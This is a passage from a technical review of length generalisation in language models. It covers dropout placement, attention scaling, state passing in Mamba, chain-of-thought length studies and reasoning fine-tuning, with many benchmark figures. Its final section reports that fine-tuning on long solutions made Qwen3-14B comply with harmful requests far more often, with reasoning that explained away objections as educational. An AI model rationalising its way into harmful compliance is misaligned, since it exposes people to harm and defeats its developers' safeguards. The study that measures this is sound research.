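| No regularisation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout, usual position | 100 | 82.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

Needle retrieval without dropout fell from perfect to zero when the input doubled in length, but with dropout after normalisation it stayed perfect at 64 times the training length. RULER scores improved too, but still fell steeply with length, and the best at 32K was 27.4.

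Every model with dropout also had the sliding window. The window alone had almost no effect, so the improvement is attributable to dropout, but the experiment does not show whether dropout would help a model whose rotary layers process the whole input.

The gain required strong dropout, which lowered scores at ordinary lengths. At a rate of 10%, the model with dropout after normalisation scored only 18.4 on needle retrieval at 32K. At 30%, dropout after normalisation lowered the RULER score at the training length by 9 points, and VPAD lowered it by 6. On standard tests with short inputs, the original model averaged 68.8, compared with 69.2 for VPAD at a rate of 10% and 67.2 at 30%.

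The benefit also appeared on more practical tasks from the HELMET benchmark. At 32K, the VPAD model scored 61.8 on learning from many examples in the prompt, 31.0 on answering questions with retrieved documents and 18.6 on questions about long documents. The model with only the sliding window scored 0, 0 and 5.7.

#### Does the shift in the mean explain the results?

The advantage of the new position fits the theory, but the shift in the mean may not be the only reason for it. Dropout after normalisation zeroes a share of the next layer's whole input, while dropout in the usual position zeroes a share of only the newest addition to the running sum. The same rate can therefore regularise the network more strongly in one position than in the other. Raising the rate in the usual position from 20% to 30% increased needle retrieval at 8K from 0.6 to 82.2, so strength matters. VPAD zeroes the same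 values as ordinary dropout after normalisation, so comparing those two is cleaner, but the comparison tests only the effect of variance.

The mismatch also exists at every input length, so the formula does not explain why the harm appears only on longer inputs. At 4K, dropout in its usual position scored slightly higher on RULER than ordinary dropout placed after normalisation. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) instead studies a change in variance that comes with longer inputs. Adding layer normalisation, which standardises the values inside the network, significantly improved accuracy beyond the training length on two retrieval tasks.

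Another experiment by Vasylenko and colleagues supports the broader claim of overfitting without relying on the formula. They averaged the weights of ten checkpoints from SmolLM3's original training and added the sliding window, with no extra training. Needle retrieval at 8K rose from 0 to 41.2. Averaging thirty checkpoints raised it to 68.2 but reduced the score at 4K from 100 to 80.4.

#### A separate gain from attention scaling

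Length-dependent attention scaling, which counteracts dilution, improved results further. For this test, Vasylenko and colleagues trained SmolLM3 on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and measured how well it learned from examples in the prompt. At 128K tokens, the VPAD model scored 66.1 without attention scaling and 74.1 with it. At 512K, the scores were 68.0 and 76.2.

This comparison has no model with scaling but without dropout. An experiment with adaptive entmax, which combines scaling with the ability to ignore low-scoring positions completely, fills part of the gap. These are the RULER scores at four times the training length of 2K:

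| Attention | Weight decay, no dropout | VPAD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.1 | 12.3 |
| Adaptive entmax | 5.4 | 21.6 |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together helped most, which suggests that they address different problems. The models with VPAD also had no weight decay, so their gain may not come from dropout alone.

Training on longer text gave better results at only some of the lengths it covered. The released version of SmolLM3 had trained on about 100 billion more tokens, with inputs of up to 64K. The model with VPAD and scaling had trained on only 1.5 billion extra tokens, yet it scored higher at 8K (62.5 against 54.5) and slightly higher at 16K (66.1 against 65.6). The released model scored higher at 32K (73.2 against 71.4) and 64K (78.2 against 72.8), but its score fell to 4.6 at 128K. YaRN, a method that rescales rotary encodings, raised this to 83.3, but the released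 model with YaRN scored only 57.4 at 512K.

### Recurrent models

Mamba 2 also benefited from dropout. It has neither softmax attention nor positional encodings, so neither can explain its failures on long inputs. Vasylenko and colleagues briefly trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on sequences of about 2,000 tokens. Without dropout, needle retrieval was perfect up to 8K and zero at 16K. With 20% dropout after normalisation, it was perfect at 16K and fell to 22.8 at 32K, or 45.0 with VPAD. RULER scores at 8K rose from 8.5 to about 18.

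They also trained small Mamba 2 models to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens. At 150 tokens, the models with weight decay copied 33% of sequences without error, compared with 43% without regularisation, 62% with dropout after normalisation and 69% with VPAD. These averages over five seeds are imprecise, with standard deviations of 14 to 22 points. At 200 tokens, every model scored zero.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu offer a more specific explanation for recurrent models. Such a model normally starts every sequence with an empty memory, so training on short sequences exposes it only to the kinds of memory state that occur early in a text. In one Mamba 2 model, the standard deviation of the memory values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192, resulting in states from which the model had never learned to make predictions.

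Their remedy, state passing, starts most training sequences with the memory left over from an unrelated sequence. After 500 steps of extra training, about 0.1% of the original amount, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens could predict text steadily in sequences of up to 128,000 tokens.

The initial memory states had to be realistic. Starting from random noise hardly helped, and noise with the same mean and variance as real states still failed in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. State passing therefore works more like data diversity than regularisation, because it adds the missing cases to training. It also improved copying at 300 tokens, where small models trained on sequences of up to 100 tokens got 47% of characters right, compared with 27% without it.

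### A penalty for inconsistent predictions

Dropout and weight decay are general methods. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, designed a regulariser specifically for length. It compares a model's predictions for the same next token when the model receives more or less of the preceding text, and penalises any difference:

$$
L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{misalign}}
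$$

Du and colleagues had noticed that, among seven existing models, those with more consistent predictions in this sense did better on long inputs. The correlation was 0.85, but with so few models it could easily reflect other differences between them. So the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with and without the penalty, on sequences of about 4,000 tokens.

The gains were small. On LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, the score rose from 24.7 to 26.6 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 27.1 with $\lambda=0.3$, but fell to 19.9 with $\lambda=1$. On BABILong, which tests reasoning over facts scattered through a long text, accuracy at 16K tokens rose from 37.9% to 40.1%.

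The penalty is based on the assumption that adding a little earlier text should hardly change the prediction. This is often true of ordinary prose but not of a flip-flop string. If the last write is just outside the shorter text but inside the longer one, the right prediction is 50/50 given the shorter text and certain given the longer one. The penalty would discourage the network from using that write.

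Du and colleagues used BABILong questions that depend on a single fact to check whether the penalty made the model ignore early text in general. When the fact was at the very start of the text, accuracy was about the same with the penalty (73%) as without it (75%). When the fact was in the middle, the penalty raised accuracy from 30% to 38%. The penalty evidently did not have this effect, but these questions do not test whether the model can keep track of a value that changes.

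### Retrieval tests and reasoning errors

Needle retrieval is much easier than reading a flip-flop string or a stream of updates, because the text in a needle test contains no earlier versions of the item that the model could retrieve by mistake.

The failures also differ in kind. SmolLM3 without dropout went from perfect retrieval to none when the input doubled in length, whereas attention glitches are sporadic. Reasoning over long inputs requires preventing a total collapse, but preventing it does not make the remaining steps reliable.

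A perfect needle score does not rule out glitches. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions at each length. A model could answer 500 independent questions without error and still have an error rate of about 0.6%, far above the lowest rate the flip-flop tests could detect.

RULER tests more than needle retrieval, including tracing links between several items, combining information from across the text and answering questions. *RULER* (2024) tested 17 models and found that almost all got worse on the other tasks as inputs grew, even when their needle-retrieval scores were perfect. One common error was failing to ignore distracting items, which is similar to the problem of outdated writes.

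SmolLM3 with dropout shows the same gap. The benchmark has 13 tasks, including the needle test, according to *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025). If the overall score is a plain average, a perfect needle score contributes 7.7 points, and the other twelve tasks averaged only about 19 to 21 at 32K with the two better forms of dropout. Vasylenko and colleagues report only the overall score, so it is unclear whether dropout improved the tracing task, which is the most relevant to reasoning errors.

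### Conflicting evidence from addition

Dropout had the opposite effect on addition, which tests reasoning more directly. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 25 million parameters on sums of up to 40 digits. Matching digits had the same label, and the networks wrote the digits in reverse order so that each carry came before the digit it affected. In the best of ten runs, the network got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right.

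A dropout rate of 20% severely reduced accuracy on 100-digit sums, while 10% made no significant difference. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 slightly increased the chance of a successful run. Some runs still reached about 80% accuracy with almost no weight decay or with a value as high as 1. No setting removed the large differences between seeds.

Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the harm from dropout to the mismatch that its usual position causes. They did not run an addition experiment, so this explanation remains untested on that task. Zhou and colleagues do not state where they applied dropout. Their networks also normalise before and after each sublayer, so the formula for the shift may not apply directly.

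Other results suggest the mismatch may not be the whole explanation. With $p=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the formula gives a shift of only 6%. In SmolLM3, 30% dropout in the usual position should have caused a larger shift, but it improved performance on longer inputs compared with no dropout. Embedding dropout, which helped on sparse flip-flops, also normally comes before the first normalisation step.

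Addition may tolerate less noise, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong and the networks were small. Repeating the experiment with 20% dropout after normalisation would help distinguish between these explanations.

Longer training also had different effects in the two studies. In Zhou and colleagues' addition study, accuracy on 90-digit sums generally rose throughout training with the best positional encoding, whereas Vasylenko and colleagues' language models got worse on long inputs as training continued. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues gave their networks randomly chosen position numbers from a range larger than the test required. Training therefore covered the position numbers of longer sums, which left less opportunity to overfit to the training length.

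Training on longer sums made a much clearer difference than regularisation. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer sums. Those trained on up to 20 digits could handle 25, those trained on up to 30 could handle 45, and those trained on up to 40 could handle 100. Increasing the number of parameters from 25 million to 268 million had mixed effects.

Even the successful networks made some errors on 100-digit sums. More than 90% of their wrong answers had just one wrong digit. The errors occurred at all positions and were about as common with a carry as without one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that attention glitches may be responsible.

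## Whether the remedies help models that write out their reasoning

Writing out its reasoning can let a model avoid the long distances that cause trouble for attention. On a flip-flop string, the model could copy the input pair by pair and write the stored bit after each pair. To produce the next bit, it needs only the pair it has just copied and the bit it wrote one step earlier. Both are a few tokens back, even if the last write was 200 instructions ago, so the text serves as memory, as the hidden state does in a recurrent network.

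Attention still has to retrieve the right items at each step. Many pairs look alike, so the model has to track its position in the input while it copies. The addition models of Nogueira and colleagues failed to do this when they skipped ten digits in the middle of a sum. The model also has to use the newest bit it has written and ignore the older ones.

A mistake can also do more damage when a model writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly. A wrong bit in the written record carries over from step to step until the next write replaces it, and in a running total no later write replaces it. When a network answers directly, retrieving the wrong bit at one read doesn't affect the next read.

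Models also have to learn the steps from examples, so they can learn a shortcut here too.

### A toy language with one training length

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each problem consists of a string of letters and one or more operations. F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Asked to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model writes the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

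In the length experiment, all the training strings had four letters:

| Letters in the test string | Whole solution correct | Edit distance of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.254 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.334 |

Edit distance measures how many letters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, relative to the length of the strings. By this measure, the models were less wrong than the zeros suggest. A four-letter answer whose only error is one or two extra or missing letters would score 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.333 at the four unfamiliar lengths, almost exactly the measured values. For IGLLQ with F1 and F2, for example, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. The models had apparently learned the operations along with a false rule, "write four letters", which fits all the training data, as the positional shortcut does in the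 copying task.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that training on more varied lengths helps. Padding every training sequence to a fixed length did not help, but joining the texts and cutting them into segments, which gave the model pieces of different lengths, improved results at unfamiliar lengths. Similarly, models trained only on problems with one number of operations failed on problems with a different number. Training on a mix of one-step and two-step problems helped with both, but when the dataset size was fixed, increasing the share of one-step problems lowered accuracy on two-step problems.

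Some errors arose inside a single step. The researchers asked a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first operation, but then wrote F2 where the prompt had F1, and carried out F2 correctly. This is a closed-domain hallucination, because the step contradicts the prompt. The models failed on practically every problem of this kind, so the error was systematic.

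A tiny amount of new data repaired such failures. Models quickly learned an unfamiliar sequence of operations when it made up about 0.00015 of the fine-tuning data. If that is a share of all 456,976 possible four-letter strings, it is about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether so few examples would also repair the failures at new lengths. They warn that such fine-tuning only slightly widens the range of familiar cases.

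#### Do the results apply to large models?

Small models trained from scratch on letter strings may not represent large language models, which have trained on text of every length. Zhao and colleagues reply that models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on two-step problems. Both then solved every two-step problem but no one-step problems. On three-step problems, LLaMA3 scored 0% and Qwen3 0.26%.

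This shows that size alone does not prevent the failure, but it answers only part of the objection. Fine-tuning used about 3 million examples in a single format (24,000 steps of 128 examples), which may have displaced more general behaviour learned in pretraining. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a large model learns written-out reasoning from varied data. GPT-5 kept a running total for more than 2,000 steps in one answer, so some models can go much further.

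The theorem in the paper does not settle the matter either. It states that the error on test data is, with high probability, at most

$$
\text{training error}+2B\,\Delta+\text{a sampling term}
$$

where $B$ is the largest possible error and $\Delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution. If no test string has the same length as a training string, $\Delta$ is 1. The limit is then at least twice the largest possible error, so the theorem is compatible with complete success as well as complete failure.

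### When writing a proof helps and when it hurts

Whether written steps help on longer problems depends on the kind of problem. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) studies this with more than 23 million statements of propositional logic, such as "if p, then p or q". The model has to decide whether each statement is true for all values of its variables. Each statement comes with a proof, or a complete failed search for one, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

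The researchers fine-tuned some models to write the proof before answering and others to answer directly. They trained both kinds on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. The loaves in the title stand for two shapes of problem. A broad family, the boule, contains many different statements of a given size. A deep one, the baguette, needs many steps per proof. These are the results for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model that they trained on each family:

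| Family of statements | Shape | Direct answer | Written proof first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Only "if … then" | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% |
| Does p occur in a list? | Narrow | 100% | 96.6% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, deep | 83.4% | 36.6% |

Direct answers became unreliable beyond the training length on the broad families, while written proofs held up better. Direct answers did better than written proofs on the narrow families. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same reversal.

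The large gap for "if … then" statements arises partly because 99% of them were true in training, compared with 14% in the test, and the direct models answered "true" far too often. When true and false statements count equally, the direct models score 59% and the proof-writing models between 67% and 70%.

In a pigeonhole problem, the task is to decide whether some hole must contain two pigeons, given which holes each pigeon may use. Proofs can become exponentially long, and the models failed to reach an answer within the 32,000-token limit in 49% of attempts. The list problem is easy because a single lookup can settle whether p occurs in the list, so writing out steps mainly adds opportunities for error.

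The benefit of proofs depends on the model writing them when it answers, not just on having been trained on them. Tong and colleagues took models that had already learned to write proofs and trained them further, either to answer directly or to keep writing proofs. On the full range of statements, median accuracy was 69% for the models that answered directly and 82% for those that wrote proofs. On "if … then" statements, it was 30% and 57%.

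#### Errors inside the proofs

Tong and colleagues also used Lean to check the steps themselves. They tested one 7-billion-parameter model per family on 100 statements with longer proofs. On "if … then" statements, the model gave 59 correct answers, but only 23 of them came after an error-free trace. For the list problem, the figures were 95 and 86. The check is strict because it also counts errors in attempts that the model later abandoned. Even so, a correct final answer is weak evidence that every step was right.

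On average, Lean accepted the first 82% of the steps in a pigeonhole trace, but only 37% of the traces were free of errors. Writing out the reasoning divided the problem into steps that the model usually got right, but not reliably enough for long proofs.

#### Why length stops mattering, and why it returns

A simpler task shows one way such a reversal can arise. It has $B$ separate chains of $D$ symbols each, and a one-layer network has to decide whether two symbols belong to the same chain. The network is trained on pairs up to a certain distance apart and tested on pairs that are further apart.

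For the network that answered directly, accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly in proportion to $1/B^2$ as the number of chains grew. In one set of runs with 50 chains, the network answered "no" to nearly every distant pair that belonged together. It had fitted the pairs in its training range without learning what the whole chain had in common.

The other network first listed every symbol in the second symbol's chain, then only had to check whether the first symbol was in the list. Without positional encodings, the order of the list makes no difference, so a distant pair looks just like a near one. This network's accuracy on distant pairs stayed high regardless of the number of chains.

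A long chain brings back dilution. The network gives its inputs almost equal weight, so in a sequence of $L$ symbols, the one that occurs twice gets a share of $2/L$ and each of the others gets $1/L$. As $L$ grows, the repeated symbol becomes harder to detect. To handle chains twice as long, the direct network had to be twice as wide, and the network that wrote a list had to be four times as wide. Scale can therefore compensate for long written reasoning, but it takes a larger increase in width than direct answers do.

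Tong and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism explains their language models, where proofs that never ended were a major problem. They also trained those models on fixed proofs, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning develops its own way of reasoning and may learn to avoid proofs that are too long to finish.

### Training with room for longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward through good steps, bad steps or almost none. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, found that the length of reasoning allowed during training affects which of these a model learns. Allowing longer reasoning is another kind of scale, since it increases the computation per example without adding parameters or data.

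They first studied looped Transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and so reason internally instead of in text. The task was to make four hops through a sequence of 12 symbols, where each hop goes to the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol. In b d a b c a, for instance, the first hop leads from the final a to the second b, and the next leads to d. The networks trained on sequences where the positions visited add up to an even number, and the unfamiliar test used sequences where they add up to an odd number.

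Accuracy on familiar sequences was close to 100% with only 2 loops, so a developer who tested only on those would have stopped there. On unfamiliar sequences, accuracy kept improving up to about 44 loops, averaged over 8 seeds.

In the other experiment, which used written-out reasoning, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 900 problems about the roots of polynomials, with different limits on answer length. Accuracy on new polynomial problems peaked at a limit of 256 tokens and then fell slightly. Accuracy on mixed arithmetic, which was not in the training data, rose steadily up to a limit of 4,096 tokens. A problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, and the results were averaged over 3 seeds. The pattern was similar for single attempts, and it persisted when every model could use 4,096 tokens in the test.

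The models' answers suggest why. With limits of 128 or 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero until the answers suddenly became shorter, and the models then learned to answer with little working. When asked about the smallest root of a cubic equation, the 256-token model listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, only one of which is correct. It then called −2 the smallest, which is the right answer but contradicts its own list. Short limits may also have destroyed the model's existing habit of careful working. If so, part of the rise in arithmetic accuracy reflects ability the model kept rather than gained.

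The 4,096-token model worked through the same problem at length, but it calculated −5 + 13 − 4 − 4 as −2 instead of 0 and wrongly rejected −1 as a root. The longer reasoning did not prevent the arithmetic error within that step, but it let the model find −1 later by factorising and still give the right answer.

#### How repetition rules out wrong solutions

Xue and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. One is that repeating an operation leaves fewer ways to fit the training data. On a clock with three hours, for example, moving the hand forward by one sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0. If training covers only the first two moves, a network that answers in one step can fit both and still send 2 anywhere. A network that has to apply the same operation twice can fit them only if that operation moves the hand forward by two, and applying it twice also correctly sends 2 to 0. Xue and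 colleagues prove that on certain larger clocks, most numbers of repetitions likewise leave only the correct rule.

#### How regularisation weakens a shortcut

The other explanation covers shortcuts that remain possible however long the model reasons. The theory splits the model's prediction into a general part $g$ and a shortcut part $h$, and training minimises

$$
L_{\text{task}}(g+h)+R_G(g)+R_H(h)
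$$

where $R_G$ and $R_H$ are the penalties that regularisation puts on the two parts.

In a worked example, the input is eight numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is twice the second number. The first number is always 1 in training and always −1 in the test. The general part can multiply the second number by at most 1.1 per step, so it needs at least eight steps to double it. The shortcut is a table with an entry for each of the 128 training inputs, so it is useless on the test inputs.

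With one step, the general part falls short by at least 0.9, so the squared error on the test is at least 0.81. With eight or more steps, the test error is at most 0.056. The training error is at most 0.006 for any number of steps, because the table makes up for the shortfall.

Extra steps make the general solution possible, and regularisation leads training to it. At eight steps, both the table and the general rule can fit the training data, so without a penalty this objective favours neither. In the example, the penalty is about 0.005 for the complete table, because it has 128 entries, and about 0.00001 for the general rule, a difference of roughly 400 times.

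This depends on the shortcut being complex enough for a complexity penalty to discourage it. "Write four letters" is a very simple rule, so the penalty might barely affect it. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts of this kind may persist even with longer reasoning. Their experiments also do not test the role of regularisation, because they did not vary its strength. The looped networks were trained without weight decay, so it cannot explain their improvement.

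### Fine-tuning on written-out solutions

Developers also teach reasoning more directly, by fine-tuning a model on worked solutions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how the results depend on the training schedule, the data and the model's existing abilities. Their main dataset pairs 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions that reach the correct answer, written by another model, Qwen3-32B. They tested the fine-tuned models on mathematics and on subjects absent from the training data, such as programming and science.

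After one pass through the training data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had improved little in several other subjects and got worse in some. Earlier researchers had concluded from such results that fine-tuning mostly teaches memorisation. When Ren and colleagues continued training for eight passes, scores in several other subjects dipped at first, then recovered and ended above their starting level. The model's answers became very long during the dip and shorter during the recovery.

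When the amount of training was fixed, repeating examples improved reasoning scores more than adding new ones. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. One pass over 20,000 examples, with the same number and size of training steps, gave 48.0% and 46.8%. However, the single pass did slightly better on HaluEval, a test of hallucination (75.2% against 72.6%). Eight passes over all 20,000 examples gave the best reasoning scores, but this run also involved eight times as much training, so the greater variety of examples may not be the only reason.

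#### What the solutions have to contain

The content of the solutions made an even larger difference. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B after eight passes over about 20,000 examples of each kind:

| Fine-tuning data | AIME24 | Programming | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Long solutions to mathematics problems | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Same problems, final summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
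| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Long solutions to a number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

In the number game Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. The game is far narrower than the collection of mathematics problems, but its long solutions helped more than short summaries of varied mathematics. The long solutions show the model how to try something, check it and go back. Varied subject matter evidently cannot replace examples of the procedure the model is supposed to learn.

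#### Dependence on the model

The same game solutions barely improved InternLM2.5-20B in mathematics, where its AIME24 score rose from 1.7% to 2.3%. It improved more in other subjects, from 17.6% to 22.1% in programming and from 20.9% to 25.3% on GPQA-Diamond. This model has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but was weaker at reasoning before fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the gain in mathematics was small because a model needs enough prior knowledge to apply a general procedure to new tasks.

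Within the Qwen3 family, larger models gained more from training on the long mathematics solutions. In programming, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 29.1% to 31.0%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test. It still wrote long answers, which suggests that it had copied the style of the solutions without learning the method.

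The benefit of each remedy depends on the others. Longer training helped a capable model with good data. With the human solutions of mixed quality, performance recovered little or not at all after the initial dip, and the smallest model did not benefit from longer training even with good data. Experiments that varied only the training time could therefore give opposite results with different models or datasets. Ren and colleagues did not test every combination of the factors, so they could not measure how strong each dependence is.

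Better reasoning also came with weaker safety. Models complied with harmful requests much more often after fine-tuning on the long solutions, but the increase was much smaller after fine-tuning on the final summaries. After training on the long solutions, 67% of Qwen3-14B's responses to such requests contained reasoning that explained away objections to answering, for instance by calling the answer educational. The figure was 31% after training on the summaries and 6% before fine-tuning.

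Training for too long can also do harm. Sixteen passes over the data did little damage when the learning rate fell gradually. When the learning rate was twice the usual value and never reduced, scores fell in most subjects, including mathematics, and answers grew longer again. Weight decay stayed at 0.01 in these runs, so it is unclear whether stronger regularisation would have delayed the decline.
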